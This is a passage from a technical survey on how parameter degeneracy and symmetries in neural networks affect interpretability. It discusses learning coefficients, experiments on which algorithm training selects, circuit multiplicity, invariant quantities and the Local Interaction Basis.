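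That geometry becomes less informative as networks grow wider. For a fixed function, the range of possible correlations with a reference matrix widens with each added neuron until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If the inputs have enough coordinates, as images usually do, these limits are −1 and 1. With ten test images, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to either limit once the network has 44 neurons more than the minimum. Theiss and colleagues use this to question a common explanation, that networks trained on harder tasks often resemble each other because harder tasks have fewer solutions. If researchers also use larger networks for harder tasks, the range of solutions need not shrink.

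As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can restore a unique similarity matrix. This choice removes auxiliary features and weights each remaining feature by its contribution to the function. The resulting matrix is the same at every width if the features meet certain conditions, as they do in all six XOR networks. The analysis covers only the symmetries on the researchers' list and only networks with one hidden layer, so it leaves out differences that arise between layers, such as the order of clipping in the example above.

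### How a program's structure shapes the loss

A network that sorts a list and one that looks for duplicates use different algorithms, not just different coordinates or surplus features. If such differences affect the geometry of the loss around the weights, we might be able to detect them without first knowing either algorithm. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) proposed studying computer programs as points in a continuous space with a loss defined on it. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) works out how a program's internal structure determines the shape of the loss near its point.

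Their programs are Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. For every combination of symbol and internal state, a table specifies what the machine writes, which state it enters and which way it moves. Another machine runs the program by looking up entries in this table. Murfet and Troiani give every entry a small probability of being misread, with a fresh chance of error at each look-up. These probabilities are the program's parameters, all zero for the original program. Near that point, the loss has the same LLC as a simpler quantity, the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer.

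Two programs that give the same answer on every input when they make no errors can still have different LLCs. Suppose one program looks up an entry once and gives the wrong answer if it misreads it. If w is the probability of misreading, the loss is the square of that probability, w², and the LLC is ½. Suppose another program looks up the same entry three times and goes with the majority. It fails only if at least two of the readings are wrong, which has probability 3w² − 2w³. For small w, its loss is therefore about 9w⁴, and its LLC is ¼.

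Murfet and Troiani prove more generally that if there are d possible kinds of misreading and the program can correct any combination of up to C misreadings, its LLC is at most d/(2(C + 1)). But the instructions that carry out the correction can also be misread, and nothing can correct an error in the final state, so the bound is useful mainly when we allow errors in only some of the entries.

The Hessian also reflects a program's structure. For each kind of misreading i and input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of look-ups at which a single misreading of kind i would make the answer wrong. The entry of the Hessian for i and j is twice the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. If a program sorts its inputs into two types and handles each with separate instructions, misreading an instruction for one type cannot affect the answers for the other. The product gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) is therefore always zero when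 i and j involve instructions for different types, so the Hessian has a block of zeros.

Their main worked example is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. Its table has 30 possible kinds of misreading. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, and found that the loss curves in only 4 of the 30 directions. In 24 of the flat directions, a single misreading never changes the answer. The other two increase one kind of misreading while decreasing another, which would require a negative probability. One of the four curved directions corresponds to the instruction to stay in the "accept" state after finding an A. An error there can make the answer wrong for every string that begins with A, so the curvature identifies a part of the program that a reader would also consider important.

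Murfet and Troiani conclude that a Bayesian learner can prefer one algorithm to another even if both always give the same answers. The theory supports this, but their comparison of two machines for the A-detecting task does not illustrate it. They varied only one entry, the same one in each machine's table, and both machines had a local learning coefficient (LLC) of ½.

The geometry also depends on how the machine that runs the program works. If the machine recognises part of a program and fetches the result from a stored list, misreadings in the skipped part have no effect, so the structure of that part does not affect the geometry. Murfet and Troiani accept this, arguing that internal structure belongs to the execution of a program and not to its table alone. In a neural network, the architecture fixes how the weights are used, so there is less to choose. But a transformer applies the same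 weight at every position in a text, and changing that weight changes all of its uses together. There is no separate chance of error at each use, so the calculation for majority voting does not carry over directly. Murfet and Troiani hypothesise that the geometry encodes the internal structure of neural networks too.

Even where that holds, the LLC can show only that two networks differ, because networks with equal LLCs may still use different algorithms. Swaps, rescalings and changes of basis do not affect the LLC, so networks with the same function but different LLCs cannot be related by any of these. But the program with the majority vote has a lower LLC merely because it repeats a step, and few people would call that a different algorithm.

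### Which algorithm does training select?

If the LLC affects which solution training finds, changing the LLCs of two competing solutions should change the result. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning* with small transformers that classify sequences of brackets. The competing solutions are two rules: Nested, which accepts a sequence only if every bracket closes properly, and Equal-Count, which accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets. The training data exclude all sequences on which the rules disagree, such as ))((, which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

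Both rules therefore fit the training data perfectly, but they are different functions. The networks in the experiment agree on the training data but not on every input, so they can be told apart without looking inside them, by testing them on the excluded sequences. A network that follows Nested rejects these sequences and scores close to 1, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0.

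When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC, and this preference grows with the number of examples. If the LLCs differ by 1, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 after 1,000 examples. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change the LLC of networks that follow each rule. The estimates suggested that adding "almost nested" sequences, which are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, would raise the LLC of Nested. They also suggested that the LLC of Equal-Count would rise with the addition of "almost equal" sequences, which have two brackets too many of one type and tend to close brackets before opening them. Both rules reject both kinds of sequence, so the added examples are not evidence for either rule.

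The researchers then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average score on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Adding "almost nested" sequences made all 100 networks learn Equal-Count. Adding "almost equal" sequences moved the networks towards Nested, but less strongly.

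Wang and Murfet also measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset. As predicted, the "almost nested" data raised the LLC of Nested networks and barely affected that of Equal-Count networks. The "almost equal" data lowered the LLCs of all the networks, although the researchers had planned for them to raise the LLC of Equal-Count networks. The LLCs of Nested networks fell most, so the difference still moved in Nested's favour. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not work well for changes this large.

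This is good evidence that examples on which two rules agree can determine which of them a network learns. The evidence that the LLC is responsible is weaker, because new examples also change training in other ways, and because the networks were trained by gradient descent, for which the Bayesian prediction is only a hypothesis.

### Testing for a shared interpretation

Comparing outputs cannot distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer on every input, such as sorting and counting in the permutation task. Sun and Toneva developed a test that compares internal activity instead and can be used without first working out either algorithm.

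Under one definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether two networks with the same function share an interpretation depends on how much detail it includes. If an interpretation has to specify every calculation in a network's circuit, only that exact circuit implements it. If it specifies only which output follows from which input, all networks with the same function implement it. We therefore have to choose a level of detail between these extremes before we can say whether two networks work in the same way.

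The test creates variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then takes two variants of one network and one of the other, and measures how well a linear map can translate the hidden activity of one variant into that of another. If the networks share an interpretation, the two variants of the same network should be closer to each other than to the third only about half the time. If the networks do not share one, those two variants should nearly always be closer. Sun and Toneva convert the results into a score called congruity, which is near 1 when the networks are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly different.

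They checked the test on their six hand-coded procedures for the permutation task, with 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting-based procedures and only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Consistent with this, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

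A linear comparison is unaffected by the change of basis in the copying network, so using the test means assuming that such networks share a representation. Surplus features are a bigger problem, since Braun and colleagues found that linear prediction can depend more on the extra features a hidden layer carries than on the function it computes. Using many variants should reduce this problem, but only if they cover the ways networks with the same interpretation can differ. The GPT-2 and Pythia models had ten variants each, made by altering components outside the circuit that earlier studies had found. So although the test required no interpretation of these models, it relied on knowledge of which components mattered.

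## Why would other possible weights matter for explaining one network?

The worry that degeneracy makes explanations ambiguous rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Many settings of the weights compute the same function as this network.
2. Some of these settings compute it by different internal means.
3. Therefore, it is ambiguous by what means this network computes the function.

The first step holds for practically every architecture. The second holds for at least some networks, since Braun and colleagues and Theiss and colleagues found that networks with the same function can differ internally. But the conclusion does not follow, because the first two steps are about a collection of networks and the conclusion is about one of them. Similarly, even if a pendulum clock and a quartz clock show the same time all day, so that the dial doesn't reveal which is which, someone can take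 the back off either one and see what kind it is.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculated how many trials it takes to tell two such networks apart by recording their internal units. They compared two small networks of noisy on-off units, one with feedback loops and one that passes the signal along a single chain. For every input, both networks give each output with the same probability at the moment of reading, so setting the input and reading the output can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit with a sensor that errs 10 per cent of the time gives odds of about 20 to 1 after 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches those odds in about four trials.

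### The actual-weights objection

Researchers know every weight in a trained network and can change any activation, so they can do more than record a few units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of explanation turns this access into a strong objection to considering other possible weights. They require a mechanistic explanation to be "ontic", meaning that the entities it mentions must really exist in the thing it explains. If someone says a pen fell from a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen, the explanation gives a complete chain of causes but fails if there is no aether. The weights a network could have had are not part of the network either, so on this view they have no place in an explanation of it.

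Causal explanations involve things that did not happen, but the actual weights are enough to determine what would have happened. If neuron A causes the slope to rise by 6, then the slope would not have risen by 6 without A. Anyone can test this by silencing A and running the network, and the result does not depend on which other weights would have computed the same function.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation. It accounts for the network's behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the structures the network learned. They adapt scientific realists' argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. In their version, it would be a remarkable coincidence for an explanation to correctly predict a network's activity at every layer, even when researchers intervene,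 without roughly matching what the network does.

This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation is approximately right, but a weaker reason to think that only one explanation could succeed. Two explanations can agree on every test anyone runs, or describe the same process in different amounts of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision a researcher needs and what concepts they start with. By themselves, the actual weights supply only one description, the full record of every calculation for a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this record is always correct but too long to be illuminating. A useful explanation has to leave most of it out, and other possible weights can matter for deciding what to leave out.

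### Quantities that a symmetry changes

Descriptions of networks often mention the size of a weight. Suppose a researcher ranks the neurons of f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(x − 4) by their incoming weights. Neuron A, with a weight of 2, ranks above neuron B, with a weight of 1. If we multiply B's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the function stays the same, but B now ranks first. If the researcher keeps only the top-ranked neuron, the output at x = 5 is 33 with the original weights and −1 with the new ones, although the full network outputs 32 in both cases.

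A has the larger incoming weight in the actual network, but this does not show that A matters more to the output. The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for an equivalent network in which both neurons contribute exactly what they did before. Comparing the weights alone is like comparing 2 metres with 90 centimetres by looking only at the numbers. Equivalent weights therefore serve as a control. If a description changes when the function and each neuron's contribution stay the same, it cannot be a description of those contributions.

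For the same reason, a large entry in an attention head's value matrix means little by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues note that researchers already work around this by studying the product of the value and output matrices. They expect trained networks to have further freedom in their weights that has no standard workaround.

Claims about behaviour should therefore not rest on quantities that differ between equivalent weights. A description of the mechanism could instead use invariant quantities, since A adds a slope of 6 and B removes a slope of 1 under either set of weights, so the argument does not show that the mechanism is ambiguous. The size of a weight can differ between equivalent networks, but it affects how further training would change the network and how much damage random errors in the weights would do, so an explanation of either might have to mention it.

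### Weights that play no part in the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that degenerate weights hide a network's structure, because a reader cannot see which weights matter to its computation. In the earlier case, where h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every example in the dataset, every set of weights in this table gives a neuron the same input on those examples.

| Weights from h₁, h₂, h₃ | Apparent effect of h₂ | Neuron's input on the data |
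|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, −1 | Raises the input | 4h₁ |
| 4, 0, 0 | None | 4h₁ |
| 3, −1, 1 | Lowers the input | 4h₁ |

If the actual weights are those in the top row, a researcher who reads them one by one will report that the neuron combines three activations and that h₂ excites it. But h₁ alone is enough to predict the neuron's input on all the data. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that when such relations hold exactly in a ReLU network, one can rewrite the network with at least one fewer connection for each free direction the relations create. In the example, the rewritten weights would be 4, 0 and 0.

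Training will not necessarily simplify the weights in this way. Weight decay favours the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which here are about 2.67, −1.33 and 1.33. All three connections remain, and h₂ now appears to inhibit the neuron.

A defender of the actual weights can argue that an experiment would show which weights are right. If a researcher raises h₂ by 1 and holds the other activations fixed, the neuron's input rises by 1, which matches the weights in the top row. This is a fact about the actual network, but no input in the dataset produces that combination of activations. The researcher therefore has to decide whether to explain how the network behaves on the data or how it would respond to such an intervention.

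Even an explanation limited to the data is not unique. The weights 0, −4 and 4 also give an input of 4h₁ there without using h₁, so a simple description could attribute the input to either h₁ alone or the difference between h₃ and h₂. The argument therefore shows that an accurate reading of the weights can be a misleading account of what the network does on its data. But it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who also wants to explain interventions on single activations, because only the actual weights correctly predict the effects of all such interventions.

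### Tests that alter the weights

Other weights matter more directly if the definition of a mechanism refers to them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines mechanisms as vectors in parameter space that add up to the network's weights. One reason to look for mechanisms there is that training builds them by changing the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests such pieces by ablation. A piece is causally unimportant for an input if one can remove any fraction of it without changing the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a stricter test, which looks for the combination of removals that damages the output most.

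Removing part of the weights moves the network to another point in parameter space, so these tests depend on which other points give the same output. For example, the earlier pair of duplicate neurons computes 3·ReLU(x) whenever their outgoing weights add up to 3. If we fix the incoming weights and the outgoing weights are (1, 2), we can split the outgoing weights in several ways.

| Piece the output needs | Piece one can remove | Weights after removing a fraction r of it |
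|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (−2, 2) | (1 + 2r, 2 − 2r) |
| (0, 3) | (1, −1) | (1 − r, 2 + r) |
| (1, 2) | Nothing | (1, 2) |

The two outgoing weights still add up to 3 after any removal, so every split passes the test, even with the most damaging choice of r. The top row attributes the whole function to the first neuron, the middle row to the second, and the bottom row to both. All three splits describe the same network with the same weights. They differ only by multiples of (1, −1), the degenerate direction, along which the outgoing weights can move without changing the output. A single neuron with an outgoing weight of 3 would allow no such choice, because removing any nonzero part of that weight would change the output.

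Most rescalings do not cause this problem, because ablation moves the weights in a straight line while the equivalent weights lie on a curve. For example, rescaling neuron A by a factor of 10 changes its incoming and outgoing weights from 2 and 3 to 20 and 0.3. Removing the whole difference between the two settings preserves the function, but removing half of it leaves weights of 11 and 1.65, so the neuron adds a slope of about 18 instead of 6.

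Some changes of basis in an attention head follow a straight line, such as the earlier one that adds the first coordinate of the value to the second. The piece that makes this change has one part in the value matrix and one in the output matrix. It passes the test if we remove equal fractions of both parts, but generally fails if we remove them separately. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* requires separate removal for pieces in different matrices. How much ambiguity degeneracy creates therefore depends on details of the test, such as whether it removes the parts together.

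This argument succeeds where the original one failed, because it derives several descriptions of one network from the freedom in its weights. But it shows only that this test does not distinguish between them. If we silence the second neuron at x = 1, the output falls from 3 to 1. The needed piece (3, 0) predicts that the output stays at 3, (0, 3) predicts 0, and only (1, 2) correctly predicts 1. Requiring pieces to predict such interventions would therefore remove the ambiguity here. Preferring fewer pieces would not, since each split has exactly one piece that the output needs. Experiments would have to show whether decomposition methods end up with different splits in practice.

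### Several explanations with the weights held fixed

A single network with fixed weights can also have many explanations. Besides finding the 85 perfect circuits described earlier in one small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that might carry each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activity with values from a different input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

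As the two hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

Parameter symmetries do not explain these numbers. The two-neuron network f has infinitely many equivalent weights but only one circuit that computes its function, because it needs both neurons. Reading the same activity as different logic gates does not change any weights either. Degeneracy does play a part in a looser sense. Cutting a circuit out of a network amounts to setting every weight outside it to zero, so each of the 85 circuits is a different point in the same parameter space that gives the same answers on the XOR data. The many circuits come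 from redundancy, which is one of several sources of degeneracy.

Redundancy also varies between questions within one model. Yavuz examined two-step questions whose answer he could change by overwriting all 12 neurons. For 13 of the 15 questions on which the models were less confident, there were also non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each change the answer when overwritten. This was true of only 4 of the 13 questions on which the models were more confident. He chose the cut-off between less and more confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. But symmetries that hold for every input cannot explain why only some questions have alternative groups, because those symmetries are the same for every question.

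The same kind of multiplicity occurs in a larger model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 picks the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They found two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96 connections. Each performed the task perfectly when all connections outside it were set to zero. They explain this by the enormous number of possible subnetworks and the way features overlap inside the model, without appealing to equivalent weights.

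It is less clear that these subnetworks are separate mechanisms. The search rewarded the second for avoiding the first's connections, and the test measures whether a subnetwork can do the task when the rest of the model is off. Removing the first subnetwork from the full model leaves about 93 per cent of the second's connections in place, but accuracy drops to 46 per cent. Either the few shared connections are essential or the rest of the model interferes, so the second subnetwork cannot simply take over when the first is removed.

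*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia models, some using common words and others using rare words. The circuits looked different, but in every model except the smallest, a core that most of them shared achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. Counting circuits can therefore greatly overstate the number of mechanisms.

### How the answer depends on the question

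*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability for an explanation task, not for a network alone. The task consists of the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations allowed, and a way to measure their errors. It is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore.

The paper's example is a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The possible explanations are circuits that contain A, B, both or neither, with any missing part fixed at 0.

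| | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits (A alone, B alone, and A and B together) perfectly reproduce the network's normal outputs. Choosing the smallest does not single one out, since A alone and B alone are equally small, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. If an explanation must also predict what happens when A or B is forced to 1, only the circuit with both parts is perfect. More generally, if at least one allowed explanation is exactly right, requiring more predictions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it.

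This network has the same redundancy as the earlier one that computes a + b − ab. If a and b are the strengths with which A and B copy the input, either can change freely while the other stays at 1. The redundancy therefore creates both the degenerate weights and the rival circuits. Asking more questions can eliminate the rival circuits without removing the degeneracy.

The paper responds to realists such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi that a true explanation may well exist, but researchers can claim to have found it only if their evidence rules out the alternatives. Full access to the weights makes this possible in principle because it allows any intervention. But access alone doesn't reveal which interventions would distinguish the alternatives in a large network, and the paper describes finding them as an open problem.

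Researchers can often answer precise questions about a network. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, such as how many attention heads are needed to carry an answer, and confirmed 220 of them by intervention. But the answers also depend on the standard used. In one small recurrent network, they counted a set of neurons as sufficient if transplanting its activity from another input produced the other input's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Between two points in training, the smallest sufficient set shrank from four neurons to three because a set of three crossed that threshold, while the network's accuracy barely changed.

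The type of intervention can matter even more. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was choosing between two capitals for a country. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied between questions. The selected neurons therefore help to explain how the model can answer such questions at all, but there is no evidence that they help to explain why it chooses Paris over Stockholm.

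## Can a network be described without relying on arbitrary features of its weights?

A description of the two-neuron network by its slopes does not depend on how its neurons are scaled. To do something similar for larger networks, researchers can compute quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged, rewrite the weights in a standard form before interpreting them, or describe a whole region of low-loss weights instead of a single point.

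### Invariant quantities

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) represents a ReLU network by the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output, and the product of each bias with the weights along each path from its neuron to an output. In f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(x − 4), neuron A has the products 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 3 = 3, and neuron B has −1 and 4. If we multiply A's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its products are still 20 × 0.3 = 6 and 10 × 0.3 = 3.

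We can compute the output from the products if we know which neurons are on. At x = 5 both neurons are on, and the output is (6 × 5 + 3) + (−1 × 5 + 4) = 32. But the products do not determine when a neuron is on. A neuron with incoming weight −2, bias −1 and outgoing weight −3 also has the products 6 and 3, but is off at x = 5. Stock and Gribonval prove that the path products and the signs of the weights together determine the weights up to positive rescaling, provided every hidden neuron has a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero outgoing weight.

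This description removes the arbitrary scales and loses nothing else, but it can be very long. A network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 21,100 weights, not counting biases, and 10 million paths from input to output. The products also still depend on the order of the neurons, and changes other than rescaling can alter them. For example, Stock and Gribonval point out that

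x = ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t

for every t. The path products that start at the two hidden biases are both −t, so they differ between networks that all compute the same function.

In an attention head, the invariant quantities are W_O W_V and W_QᵀW_K or, with rotary position encoding, W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K for every distance Δ between two positions. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, condenses this family of matrices into one number,

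ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K − W_QᵀW_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model accepts. If ρ is zero, position has no effect on the head's scores at those distances, whatever the input. Rotating the residual stream changes the entries of these matrices but not the sums of their squares, so ρ also stays the same under that symmetry.

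Computing ρ does not require running the model, but ρ gives some information about what a head does. Bento compared ρ with a measure of how strongly each head acts as an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding the last occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion weights, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads always had low values of ρ, within the bottom 7 per cent in one model and the bottom 30 per cent in another. This makes sense because an induction head attends to matching content wherever it occurs. But a head with a low ρ is not necessarily an induction head, and a head with a high ρ may still attend without regard to position on a given text.

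Even ρ depends partly on arbitrary features of the weights. Weights that add the same amount to all of a query's scores change W_QᵀW_K, and therefore ρ, but not where the head attends. Bento expects weight decay to keep this effect small.

Overlooking the symmetries can cause problems in practice. Engineers sometimes shrink a model by removing the attention heads whose weights have the smallest gradients, meaning that the loss changes most slowly with those weights. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K halves the gradient for W_Q and doubles it for W_K. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that such rescalings can rank the heads in any order without changing the function, as long as none of the gradients involved is zero. In 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, two of the three heads with the largest gradients typically dropped out of the top three after rescaling.

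The largest effect occurred in a classifier of film reviews, from which Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients. Accuracy was then 50.92 per cent with the original trained weights and 94.84 per cent with equivalent rescaled ones, although the two sets of removed heads differed in only four places. Kim rescaled the weights deliberately, and eight public models had only mild imbalances between their paired matrices, but even the mildest rescalings tested changed some choices of heads.

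Multiplying the size of each gradient by the size of the corresponding weights cancels the scaling factor. With this score, Kim found the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. This agreement does not guarantee that the chosen heads are the right ones to remove. Kim also constructs a score that is unaffected by any change of basis between two matrices, but it applies only to their product as a whole. It cannot score the individual coordinates between them, because those depend on the choice of basis.

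*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) makes a similar argument about tools that translate a transformer's internal activity into words. It considers multiplying the residual stream by a different positive factor after each block of layers and adjusting the rest of the network to compensate. A tool that only multiplies the activity by a matrix still works, because its result is scaled by the same factor, but a trained translator that also adds a constant needs refitting, because the constant is not scaled. A standard transformer cannot be rescaled this way exactly, because it has no multiplier on the connection that carries the stream past each block, but another network with the same function could be.

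### Standard forms

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to pick one representative from each set of equivalent weights and analyze only that one. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) compares this to choosing a coordinate frame in physics and proposes rewriting transformers in terms of invariant quantities instead.

For the two-neuron network, we could rescale each neuron until its incoming weight is 1, then order the neurons by the size of their outgoing weights. The network becomes 6·ReLU(x + ½) − ReLU(x − 4), and every swapped or rescaled version leads to the same form. Kim used a similar rule for attention heads, rescaling each pair of matrices to equal size before computing gradients. In all 14 tests that ranked heads across a whole model, the same heads were then removed from the original and rescaled versions.

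An ordering rule becomes unstable when two neurons are nearly tied. For example, if a network consists of 2.01·ReLU(x − 4) and 2.00·ReLU(x + 1), and one more training step reduces the larger outgoing weight from 2.01 to 1.99, a rule that orders neurons by outgoing weight will swap them.

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form before the step | 2.01·ReLU(x − 4) | 2.00·ReLU(x + 1) |
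| Standard form after the step | 2.00·ReLU(x + 1) | 1.99·ReLU(x − 4) |

One weight has changed by 0.02, but the first neuron's bias has jumped from −4 to 1. Someone following "the first neuron" through training would conclude that its function had changed. Averaging the two standard forms gives two neurons with a bias of −1.5. Their output at x = 1 is 0, whereas both original networks output 4 there.

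A different ordering rule would still make the standard form jump, just at different weights. With the incoming weights fixed at 1, each neuron is a point in a plane whose coordinates are its bias and outgoing weight. Two neurons can trade places in this plane without ever meeting. The network then has the same two neurons as at the start, so its standard form must also be the same. But if the standard form never jumped, each neuron would keep its position in the list as it moved, and the list would end up in the opposite order. Matching the neurons of two networks directly avoids the jump, but it gives no standard description of either network alone.

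The rule is also a choice. If we set the size of the outgoing weights to 1 instead, the original network becomes ReLU(6x + 3) − ReLU(x − 4), and neuron A's bias is 3 instead of ½. We can interpret such a number only if we know which rule produced it.

### The interaction basis

Setting neurons' incoming weights to 1 does not remove the freedom that some weights have only because of relations in the data. The interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues is a standard form for this kind of freedom. It replaces each layer's neurons with new axes, called features, derived from the network's activity and gradients on a dataset.

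In the earlier case, h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every input. Suppose also that h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the next layer has one neuron, whose weights on h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 5, 1 and −1.

1. Remove the directions that the activations do not use. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions and measures how much the activations vary along each. Along (1, 1, −1) they do not vary at all, since h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is always zero, so this direction goes. The method rescales the remaining directions until the variance along each is 1. In the example, h₁ and h₂ can serve as the two remaining coordinates.
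2. Remove the directions that do not affect what comes later. On the data, the neuron's input is 4h₁. It changes by 4 for each unit of h₁ and does not depend on h₂, so h₂ goes too.
3. Align the remaining axes with the next layer. The method turns them towards the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive, and multiplies each by that sensitivity. Only one axis is left here, and the feature is 4h₁.

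The weights (4, 0, 0), (3, −1, 1) and (0, −4, 4) are equivalent on the data and lead to the same feature, so the method removes the ambiguity about which activations the neuron uses. The features are Λ^(1/2)·V·D^(−1/2)·U·f, where f holds the activations minus their averages. U turns the axes to the PCA directions, D^(−1/2) equalises the variances, V turns the axes towards the next layer, and Λ^(1/2) scales them by importance. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, so the next layer's features are always available.

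In the original proposal, the second step measured the effect on the network's final output. The tested version is called the Local Interaction Basis because it measures only the effect on the next layer, which takes less compute. If all the layers are linear, each feature in this basis affects only one feature in the next layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues show that an invertible change of coordinates within a layer can at most flip the axes of the original basis, unless two directions are equally important. In that case, any rotation of those two axes is as good as any other. Near-ties make the basis unstable, as they do the ordering of neurons. For example, if the matrix describing the layer's effect on the output is [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]], the axes are the two original coordinates. Replacing it with [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 1]] changes no entry by more than 0.01 but turns the axes by 45 degrees.

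The basis also depends on the dataset and on how little variance or effect a direction must have for the method to discard it. The derivation assumes that one can average activations and gradients separately and treat each layer on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues call these assumptions strong.

### Testing the basis on real networks

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) compared their method with PCA alone, which can keep directions that later layers ignore. They measured how strongly each feature influenced each feature in the next layer, then removed the weakest connections as long as performance stayed within a set limit.

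The results for modular addition were mixed. The researchers trained five small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. Earlier work had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. In the middle layer, PCA produced about 14 features with no apparent use across the five networks, and the new method produced 3. But in four of the five networks, the new method's features were no more likely than PCA's to follow a single frequency. The new method needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feedforward layer in only three. The clearest diagram, in which different frequencies form mostly separate groups, shows the network on which the method worked best.

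The method did better on small networks that classify photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks, and in one of them, 25 connections between each pair of layers preserved almost all of the accuracy. It also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, which PCA spread over several directions. In the final layer, this direction alone distinguished a random animal from a random vehicle 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for the full network.

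To test this interpretation, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction as they describe, although some improvement was likely anyway, because the replacement gave the network part of the right answer.

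In two language models, GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M (a one-million-parameter model trained on simple stories), the new features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. In GPT-2 small, the four most important new features tracked a word's position in the text, but PCA found similar ones. Most of the other new features made little sense. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to some surnames beginning with H, but this pattern did not explain its weaker responses.

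The connections also remained dense. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of them with either method before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new method had only a slight, noisy advantage. Its advantage was consistent in the attention and feedforward layers of TinyStories-1M, but the researchers found no separate groups of features in either model.

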